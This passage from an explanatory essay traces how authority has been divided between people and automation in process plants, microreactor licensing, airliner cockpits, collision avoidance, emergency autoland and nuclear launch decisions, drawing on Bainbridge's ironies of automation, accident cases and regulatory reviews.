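Bainbridge wrote her paper four years after Three Mile Island, mainly about plants like these. She argues that designers who see operators as unreliable try to replace them, automating what they can and leaving people with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In some plants, normal running and shutdown are automatic, while operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions manually. This leaves them with the hardest work, without the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

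Bainbridge argues that operators lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Yet when an operator has to take over from the automation, something has probably gone wrong, so the work requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge suggests that the first automated plants relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

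Monitoring an automatic system is no easier, since experiments on vigilance found that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. FirstEnergy's dispatchers didn't notice when theirs failed in 2003. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster and considers more factors than a person, the person also can't check each decision in time, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

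Her remedies depend on how quickly trouble develops and whether the plant can stop. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic whatever it costs. If that response can't be made reliable enough and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. For slower failures, operators need regular practice, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. The best automated plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

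The paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it doesn't measure how often lost skills cause accidents. Three Mile Island is an imperfect example because its operators were poorly trained to begin with. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable in three areas that rely heavily on it, but the ironies remained.

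### Whether a person improves a reliable machine

In more recent experiments with reliable automated support, people and machines together have tended to perform better as the machine took over more of the task. Human supervisors who step in can also cause delays or replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

This can happen even if the supervisor is good. Suppose a safety system responds wrongly in one emergency out of 1,000. A supervisor notices half of its errors but also cancels one in 200 of its correct actions. Over 1,000 emergencies, the supervisor prevents half an error on average and adds about five, so the total rises from 1 to about 5.5. To reduce errors overall, the supervisor would have to cancel fewer than about one in 2,000 correct actions. That limit gets stricter as the safety system gets more reliable.

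These findings partly support Bainbridge, who also thought people were badly suited to checking a machine that outperforms them. She cited an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse because operators still made every decision themselves and now had to check the computer as well. The disagreement is over whether a company should respond by removing people who add little or by paying for the training and displays that would make them useful.

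The choice depends heavily on situations that nobody planned for. An experiment can measure how a machine handles the faults researchers introduce, but a real plant will eventually have a fault that its designers missed. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a person would help then, and Three Mile Island provides mixed evidence, since people there cancelled the injection but also found the leak.

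The arithmetic also assumes that the supervisor can cancel the machine's actions. If people can start a shutdown but not cancel one, they can still catch some of the machine's failures to act, while their own mistakes mostly result in lost production. The British rule that operators may start safety systems but not cancel their correct actions is close to this arrangement. The rule can't settle every case, because a machine may start a safety system when it shouldn't, and then someone has to decide whether its action is correct.

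### Small reactors with nobody on site

The NRC has worked on policy for microreactors since 2020, and in 2026 it proposed rules that could let some run with nobody on site, though each would still have licensed operators. Microreactors typically produce less than about 20 megawatts, and their developers want to build them in factories and deliver them to places like remote towns, military bases and data centres. A control-room crew that costs little per unit of electricity at a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost 200 times as much per unit at a 5-megawatt plant.

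The NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, on 30 March 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). On 1 May it published a proposal, Part 57, for microreactors and other low-risk designs. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* says companies could include remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation in their applications.

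To qualify, a company would have to show that even a serious accident would expose the most affected member of the public to less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The amount of fuel in the reactor would also have to be below a limit. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) divides the plants by whether they need operators to keep the public's exposure within the dose limit.

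| | Operator-dependent plant | Operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Must operators act to keep an accident within the dose limit? | Yes | No |
| Operators' licences | The NRC licenses each person | A general licence covers everyone who meets the conditions |
| Examinations | The NRC or the company runs them, and the NRC decides who gets a licence | The company runs them under a programme that the NRC has approved |
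| Medical fitness | Required | No comparable requirement |
| Means of shutting down by hand at once | Required | Required |

An autonomous plant needn't use AI. The case for plants that don't depend on operators rests mainly on physical properties, such as fuel in which the reaction weakens as it heats up and cooling that works without pumps. The NRC can check these properties before the reactor starts, but it would be much harder to check the judgement of a machine-learning system in advance.

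The proposal could also move decisions about a reactor's power output from the control room to software outside the plant. Current rules don't let an American reactor adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals. Part 57 would allow this if the plant had suitable safeguards, which could be automatic controls, automatic protection or a qualified person watching continuously. A grid company's software could then change the reactor's output without an operator approving each change, though people would still set the limits.

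Remote operation also needs a communication link, which hackers could attack. The proposal requires a cybersecurity programme matched to the harm an attack could cause.

Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the NRC asked for comments specifically on remote and autonomous operation. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for a final rule, which was apparently still pending in late October. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that on 22 October the NRC finalised a different rule, on using data from government test reactors, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since President Trump ordered faster reviews. Critics say those orders weaken the regulator's independence.

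Even at the operator-independent plants, operators would keep the authority to break the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if public safety required it, because the NRC acknowledges that it can't predict every situation. The NRC also expects that operators at some plants may go very long periods without needing to work the controls by hand. Companies would have to keep their operators proficient, but wouldn't have to give them a full simulator of the plant. The operators would thus be responsible for unforeseen emergencies after perhaps years without touching the controls, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about.

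## The flight deck: from five crew members to two pilots

Unlike a chemical plant, an airliner in flight can't shut down and wait. Airlines have been automating flying since the 1930s, but they still put two pilots at the controls.

On a long ocean crossing in the late 1940s, a cockpit might hold two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The three non-pilot jobs disappeared one by one, and by the end of the 1980s manufacturers were designing even the largest airliners for two pilots. Very long flights carry extra pilots, but only so that the others can rest.

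| Period | What machines took over | Who worked in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s–1930s | Keeping the aircraft level and on a heading | One pilot on most American airliners, then two |
| 1940s–1950s | Holding an altitude and following a radio beam | Up to five people on ocean flights |
| 1960s–1970s | Landing in fog and working out the aircraft's position | Usually three people, as radio operators and then navigators left |
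| 1980s | Following a whole route, monitoring the engines and limiting the pilot's commands | Two pilots on new designs |
| Since 1990 | Choosing how to avoid a collision | Two pilots |

The autopilot took over much of the pilots' work, but no airline dropped a pilot because of it. The crew members airlines cut had handled the radio, the navigation and the engines.

### Automatic flight, and why pilots still land by hand

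Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot near Paris in June 1914. He flew past the judges of a safety competition with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. A spinning gyroscope resists changes in direction, so it provides a steady reference for detecting tilt. When the aircraft tilted, Sperry's device moved the control surfaces to correct it. Airlines began using autopilots regularly about twenty years later.

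Early autopilots could only hold a course. The flight management computers that airlines introduced in the early 1980s could follow a complete route. Pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the winds. The computer calculates the speeds, the climb and where to start descending, and the autopilot follows the result.

In 1988 Airbus introduced the A320, a fly-by-wire airliner, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers instead of pulling on cables. In normal operation, the computers block commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets roughly the steepest climb the wings can support. The pilot still chooses where to go, but the computers ultimately limit how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre.

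Automatic landing is older than the jet airliner. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding* describes how an American army transport, guided by five radio beacons, landed in Ohio in August 1937 without any of the three men aboard touching the controls. The army didn't pursue the idea. British European Airways, which often had to land in fog, made the first automatic landings with paying passengers in its Trident jets in 1965.

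Most large airliners can now land automatically, but pilots make about 99% of landings by hand. No regulator publishes a count, so this figure relies on estimates from people in the industry, such as the airline pilot and author Patrick Smith, who puts automatic landings at less than 1%.

An automatic landing usually depends on a precise radio beam from the airport. Other aircraft and vehicles can distort the beam, so controllers leave bigger gaps between arrivals when crews are relying on it, and the runway handles fewer flights. Many runways lack suitable equipment. Automatic systems also have lower crosswind limits than pilots. An automatic landing saves the crew little work, since they have to prepare for it and watch closely, ready to take over within a second or two. So crews mostly use it when they can't see well enough to land themselves, and otherwise land by hand to stay in practice.

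Sixty years after a Trident airliner landed automatically in 1965, pilots still do most landings, because airlines have little use for automatic landing in good weather. A 1965 forecast that machines would soon do most landings would have correctly judged what the technology could do but overestimated how much airlines would use it.

### How the cockpit filled up and emptied

Accidents, unions and costs affected the size of American crews at least as much as technology did. Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, writes in the agency's staff magazine that federal rules required only one pilot before 1931 (FAA, 1981). Airlines resisted adding a second because their aircraft carried so few people. An executive whose flights averaged just over seven passengers called a bigger crew "an economic absurdity".

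From October 1931, the government required a copilot on scheduled flights if the aircraft could carry 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds. The most popular airliners of the next few years were heavier than that, so two pilots became standard. The number of pilots an airliner needs has stayed at two for about ninety years.

Flight engineers started out as travelling mechanics. Pan American put one on its Latin American flights in 1933 because many airfields there had nobody who could repair an aircraft. As engines became more complicated, the engineer's job shifted to managing them in flight. Pilots counted 188 items that needed attention in the cockpit of the DC-3, the main airliner of the late 1930s. The four-engine Constellation of 1946 had 629, but Lockheed gave 395 of them to a flight engineer, which left 234 for the pilots.

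After a series of crashes in 1947, regulators required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Komons calls this an odd rule. Weight is a poor guide to workload, and the lack of an engineer hadn't caused any of the crashes. The rule also didn't apply to the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been involved in most of the crashes.

When jets arrived in the late 1950s, the unions fought over who should sit in the third seat. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) insisted that the engineer be a qualified pilot, while the engineers' union defended its members' jobs. American Airlines and several others avoided strikes by carrying both a third pilot and an engineer, so their crews grew to four just as the aircraft became easier to operate. The fourth man had no meaningful duties, and colleagues called him the "featherbird".

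Airlines eliminated the jobs of radio operators and navigators with less resistance. Better voice radio let pilots talk to controllers directly. By the early 1970s, inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations, was replacing navigators on ocean routes.

In 1965 the FAA abolished the 80,000-pound rule and began to assess the workload in each new design. It approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots, but ALPA demanded three on all new jets. Several airlines agreed to put a third pilot on the 737, where he had to sit in a folding seat that government inspectors could claim without notice. Airlines therefore couldn't give him any essential duties, as Komons explains in the second part of the FAA (1981) history. Piedmont got rid of the third pilot by offering the other two higher pay and shorter hours. Wien, an Alaskan airline, went through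 a 21-month strike to do the same.

### The task force of 1981

The dispute reached its peak over the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA threatened a nationwide stoppage for 2 March 1981. After President Reagan promised an independent review, the union called off the stoppage and agreed to accept the result.

The review's three members had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the new generation of airliners, including the Boeing 757 and 767. They were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an air force general. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes ten days of public hearings and dozens of flights in the cockpit.

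Supporters of a third crew member argued that he could look out for other aircraft, take over work when the pilots were busy and replace a pilot who fell ill. They also said that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and sometimes added work. Airlines and manufacturers replied that two-person crews already had a good record, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

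Each side had statistics to support its case, so the task force compiled its own. It found 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had listed a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
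| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large difference in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries to passengers and cabin crew on Boeing 747s, so it is not evidence about the effect of cockpit crew size. Three-person crews do better in the last row because their aircraft tended to make longer flights. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures, since most accidents happen near airports.

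They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' records and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe", which is a stronger claim. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With such small numbers, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to about 40% above it. The data were good evidence against a large benefit from the third crew member, but couldn't rule out a modest one.

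Some of the other evidence favoured three-person crews. In voluntary reports to a NASA safety system, two-person crews more often described straying from their assigned altitude. When three-person crews reported a near-collision that someone had noticed in time to act, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first 37% of the time, slightly more than an equal share. But three-person crews also reported more near-collisions per departure. McLucas and colleagues gave the voluntary reports little weight because nobody had checked them and many didn't state the crew size.

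The task force unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that safety didn't justify adding a third. It said two pilots could potentially fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to the usual certification. It also recommended better ways of measuring workload and more FAA staff who understood software.

The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the decision a blow to ALPA. The union's leaders kept their promise to accept it. In August the pilots at United Airlines, who had led the opposition, agreed to fly the 737 with two people and the 767 with however many the FAA required. Komons doubts that the task force was the only reason. Congress had recently deregulated the airlines, and a third pilot could cost $200,000 a year for each aircraft. A union official at United said the extra pilot had put the company at a serious competitive disadvantage.

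This is the competitive pressure that the delegation premise describes, and it changed the minds of the people who had been resisting. By then, though, regulators had assessed the aircraft and two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures.

Before the ruling, Boeing had planned to build the first 767s with a flight engineer's station, and Eastern Air Lines had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on the 757, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. After the ruling, both aircraft entered American service with two pilots. The Australian airline Ansett still took its 767s with an engineer's station because of an agreement with its unions. The two-pilot 747-400 followed in 1989, and flight engineers gradually disappeared as airlines retired their older jets.

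### Überlingen: obeying the machine

In June 1981, while the task force was still at work, the FAA chose a design for a device to prevent mid-air collisions. The device, called TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and warns the pilots if one gets too close. The more advanced version gives instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft both have it, the units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. By the end of 1993, all but the smaller American airliners had to carry it.

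That left open what a pilot should do if TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed this less than a minute before they would meet and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the 757's crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

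The two aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller, who had left the 757 at its existing height. The danger came from letting each crew decide which to follow. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already exposed the same problem.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller tells them something else. The only exception is if the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Giving TCAS priority made sense because it updates about once a second and coordinates with the other aircraft, while a controller's radar picture can be several seconds old.

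The rule moved authority from a person to a machine after an accident in which the machine had worked. Of the four stages of automation, TCAS performs the first three, gathering the information, analysing it and choosing the manoeuvre, and the pilot carries the manoeuvre out. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also perform this last stage.

### Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

Two later disasters exposed opposite faults in the way designers had divided control between pilots and machines.

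Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked at least two of its three airspeed probes. The probes were all of the same kind, so the same fault could affect them all. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one who was flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft had climbed nearly 3,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot acted on it effectively. The warning then stopped because the measured airspeed was too low for the computers to treat as valid. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. The airspeed readings had recovered within about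 a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

French investigators found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The copilots had nominal control of a flyable aircraft, but they couldn't control it effectively because they lacked practice and couldn't make sense of their instruments. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, and it later required training in recovering from full stalls.

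On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the automation kept acting when it should have stopped. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in a single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

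Faulty readings repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail, but the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS and didn't work out what was happening. The Ethiopian crew knew about it and cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

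The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, and the crew on that flight had landed safely. Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's folding seat had helped them diagnose it. A single case is weak evidence for having a third crew member, but this is the kind of emergency that ALPA had in mind in 1981.

Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilot can't counteract it with the control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator. MCAS still acts without anyone's approval, so the changes mainly restricted it, but they also restored the pilots' power to override it.

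### Experiments on pilots and automation

Accident reports can't show how often people rely too much on a machine, because nobody investigates flights that end well. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tried to measure this overreliance in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students perform a simulated flying task that included monitoring a set of gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right.

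Students who had the aid showed automation bias in two ways. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the gauges without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots, who may be more careful than students at a desk with nothing at stake. All the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although other instruments showed that it was running normally. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka's team found that pairs of students were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of mistake. A second person may therefore be good at catching a colleague's slips but much less useful for catching an error in a machine that they both trust.

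In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots lose skills, as Bainbridge had predicted. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

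The study was small and compared pilots with one another at one point in their careers, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. Still, its results fit Air France 447, where the copilots' main difficulty was understanding what the aircraft was doing. The results also suggest that an hour of hand-flying in clear weather, with the map display switched on, wouldn't restore the skills that matter most.

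In an earlier experiment, Casner and two colleagues presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies such as a stall, either in the form used in training or without warning. The pilots handled the familiar versions well but were slower and less consistent when surprised. A pilot can therefore pass every scheduled test and still have less effective control than the results suggest.

### One pilot in cruise

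Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could let long flights carry fewer relief pilots. European rules currently require two pilots on all commercial jets and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether the proposal would be as safe as the present arrangement. In 2025 it concluded that equal safety couldn't be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits.

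Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They considered solo shifts of up to 150 minutes. EASA lists five main concerns:

- **Incapacitation.** A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated, according to one simulator study. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors aren't yet as good, especially at detecting partial incapacitation, and medical examinations can't predict more than half of cases.
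- **Fatigue and drowsiness.** A pilot alone with little to do may become bored or doze off. Cabin crew could look in, but they can't watch continuously.
- **Sleep inertia.** People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and it isn't clear what decisions a pilot could safely make in that time.
- **Cross-checks.** Two pilots check each other's actions. Software might check some predictable tasks, but a pilot alone would have to check the rest without help.
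- **Physiological needs.** The pilot would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet every two hours or so on average. One who couldn't wait would leave the aircraft to a colleague who had just woken up.

The sleeping pilot would be little help in a sudden emergency. Air France 447 had two pilots in the cockpit when the trouble started, and it crashed in about an eighth of the time that sleep inertia can last.

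The finding doesn't prove that the proposal is dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the planned equipment. In one of the simulator experiments, sleep inertia had no visible effect on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, although few pilots took part and the crews reported difficulty working as a team again. Rutten and colleagues also expected little financial benefit unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

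The burden of proof had shifted since 1981. The American task force accepted two-person crews because it could find no clear difference in the accident record. EASA wanted evidence that one pilot would be as safe as two, and no airline has a record of millions of single-pilot jet flights to provide it. The agency now plans to develop "smart cockpit" equipment, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, and to test it with two pilots still on board. If it works well, the case for removing one of them may become stronger.

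ALPA opposes any such reduction. *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article by Freeze in the union's magazine, calls two pilots on the flight deck an airliner's most important safety feature. In 2018 the union's supporters sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours opposing a proposal to fund research into single-pilot and remotely piloted cargo flights, and Congress dropped it. ALPA's case for the second pilot closely resembles its old case for the third, but that doesn't make it wrong. Each removal takes away a larger share of the crew's ability to check itself, and removing the second pilot would leave nobody to take over if the remaining one collapsed.

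### The Citation exemptions

While European regulators were declining to reduce crews, the American regulator, the FAA, announced in late September 2026 that it would end a reduction it had allowed for over forty years. Its exemptions let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citations, small business jets that normally need two. The decision affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

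The FAA granted the first exemption in 1984. It said that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, that owners would save money, and that the flights would provide evidence for future rules. Later it gave exemptions to training companies, which could authorise individual pilots to fly alone.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives several reasons for the change. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, required flight training done in a ground device, and improper tests, some with falsified records. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The arrangement was also hard to supervise because the training company held the exemption but had no further contact with the pilot, who might not find out that the exemption had ended.

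The agency also found that over 18 years these Citations had about twice the accident rate of other Citation models when both were flown by one pilot. The other models can be certified for a single pilot, so the result is consistent with the principle that crew size should depend on cockpit design. But the FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, so heavier use of some models could account for part of the difference. Poor training could also account for part of it.

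FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later told an October conference that single-pilot flights under the exemptions had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That would be more direct evidence for a second pilot, but the comparison isn't in the notice. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that business aviation groups have asked the FAA to release its data. They also complain that the decision punishes pilots who followed the rules along with those who didn't. Bedford said he was willing to keep talking, and the groups have suggested allowing single-pilot flights again with extra training and approved aircraft modifications.

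This reversed a crew reduction, but the FAA didn't take any authority from a machine, and the Citations' autopilots can still do everything they did before. The change was also unusually practical because the aircraft still had a second seat with controls, and owners could hire qualified pilots to sit in it. An airline that wanted flight engineers back would need to rebuild its cockpits and train people for a job that hardly exists any more.

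### Emergency landings and AI

Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency if the pilot collapses. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, first for a single-engine Piper. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot seems incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on distance, fuel, weather and runway length, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

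Autoland is similar to the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It performs all four stages of the task, including choosing where to land, which airline pilots normally decide themselves. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, its first known use in a real emergency. The two pilots on board were conscious and, according to their company, chose to leave it on.

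No airliner in service has an equivalent. Airbus announced in 2023 that it had tested automatic emergency diversion and landing on an A350, but a system for airliners would have to cope with heavier traffic, longer runways and a much wider range of failures. It also would not replace the cross-checking that a second pilot provides on a normal flight.

None of this equipment needs AI that learns from data, which regulators are only beginning to address. Engineers can trace ordinary flight software back to written requirements and test it against them. A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data, so this method works less well for it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposed starting with low-risk uses and distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use.

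EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and by September 2026 the agency was still preparing its responses to public comments, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its guidance to more advanced automation, including operations where the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. The cockpit system among the finalists in an EASA competition that September only helps pilots organise information and compare options, and its developer says that the pilot still makes the decision.

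## Nuclear launch: why the decision stayed with people

Nuclear missiles have steered themselves to their targets since the 1950s, and computers have helped warn of attacks for almost as long. But as far as outsiders can tell, no country has ever let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. That decision is the middle of five steps from warning to impact, and people have kept it almost entirely to themselves.

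| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and radars track the missiles | Watch the displays |
| Assessment | Computers estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Almost nothing | Decide whether to fire, and at what |
| Transmission | Networks, and sometimes rockets, carry the coded order to the forces | Send the order and check that it is genuine |
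| Delivery | The missile flies itself to the target | Launch it, after which nobody can call it back |

In 1968 the American air force introduced a computer network to transmit launch orders automatically, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). A person had to start the transmission, but the network could then deliver the orders even if an attack destroyed the command centres. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds.

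Assessment still took a lot of human work. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American process. Satellites look for heat and radars look for a solid object, so the same error is unlikely to affect both. When a sensor picked up something odd, duty officers at four command posts held a conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If the threat still seemed possible, more senior officers joined a second kind of call, which happened four times between January 1979 and June 1980. A third kind would have included the president, but none had ever been held.

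### Who can order a launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers would normally join the discussion if there were time, but the president doesn't need their agreement.

Lower in the chain of command, the rules make it hard for anyone to act alone. Under the two-person rule, nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon without a second qualified person present, and launching a missile takes at least two officers acting together. Many weapons also have coded locks that prevent arming until the crew enters a code from higher command. These precautions protect against a rogue or confused officer but offer little protection against a confused president, although officers can refuse an order they consider illegal.

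The Soviet Union spread launch authority more widely. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the general secretary almost certainly couldn't order a launch alone, and that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably had to take part. In peacetime, the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a "preliminary command" that switched on the necessary links. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

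Human control hasn't always meant control by political leaders. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed for an all-out attack. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders also had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

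### The case for letting a machine decide

The main argument for automating the decision is that people may not have time to make it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, once received a report of a missile launched off Oregon. He later told Brzezinski it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

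Planners also feared a strike on the leadership. If the first missiles killed everyone who could order retaliation, an enemy might hope to escape it. A machine that could retaliate by itself would remove that hope. It might also make a leader less tempted to fire on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader surviving.

Governments found ways other than automation to deal with the danger that an attack would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. The United States put command posts in aircraft and gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter can order retaliation after the prime minister's death, much as a machine could, but a captain has to be convinced that Britain has been destroyed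 before opening it.

The first argument against automating nuclear launch is that a mistaken strike cannot be undone, whereas a stock exchange can cancel trades and a chemical plant can restart after an unnecessary shutdown.

A machine would also have to be extremely accurate. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections from January 1979 through June 1980 that might have threatened North America, or about 98 a year. If a computer had judged each one and wrongly launched missiles in one case out of 1,000, it would have started a nuclear war about once a decade. To be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 detections without an error, which would take roughly 3,000 years at 98 a year.

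Simulations could speed up the testing, but they might not resemble a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear strike. A country preparing to attack may also look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears an attack. A system could therefore work perfectly in peacetime for decades and gain its owners' trust without providing much evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

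Leaders also had a political reason to refuse automatic launch, because it would take away their most important power. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they thought it was an accident. An automatic system would have fixed the response in advance. But a desire for control can also favour automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces so that fewer officers have to be trusted with them.

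Odom thought the warning systems weren't good enough even for rapid human decisions. In 1979 he objected to a new option in the American war plan for launching missiles while under attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he thought the sensors couldn't reliably show that American missiles were the targets, and that retaliation would hit "empty Soviet silos". He soon had more evidence from false alarms.

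### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

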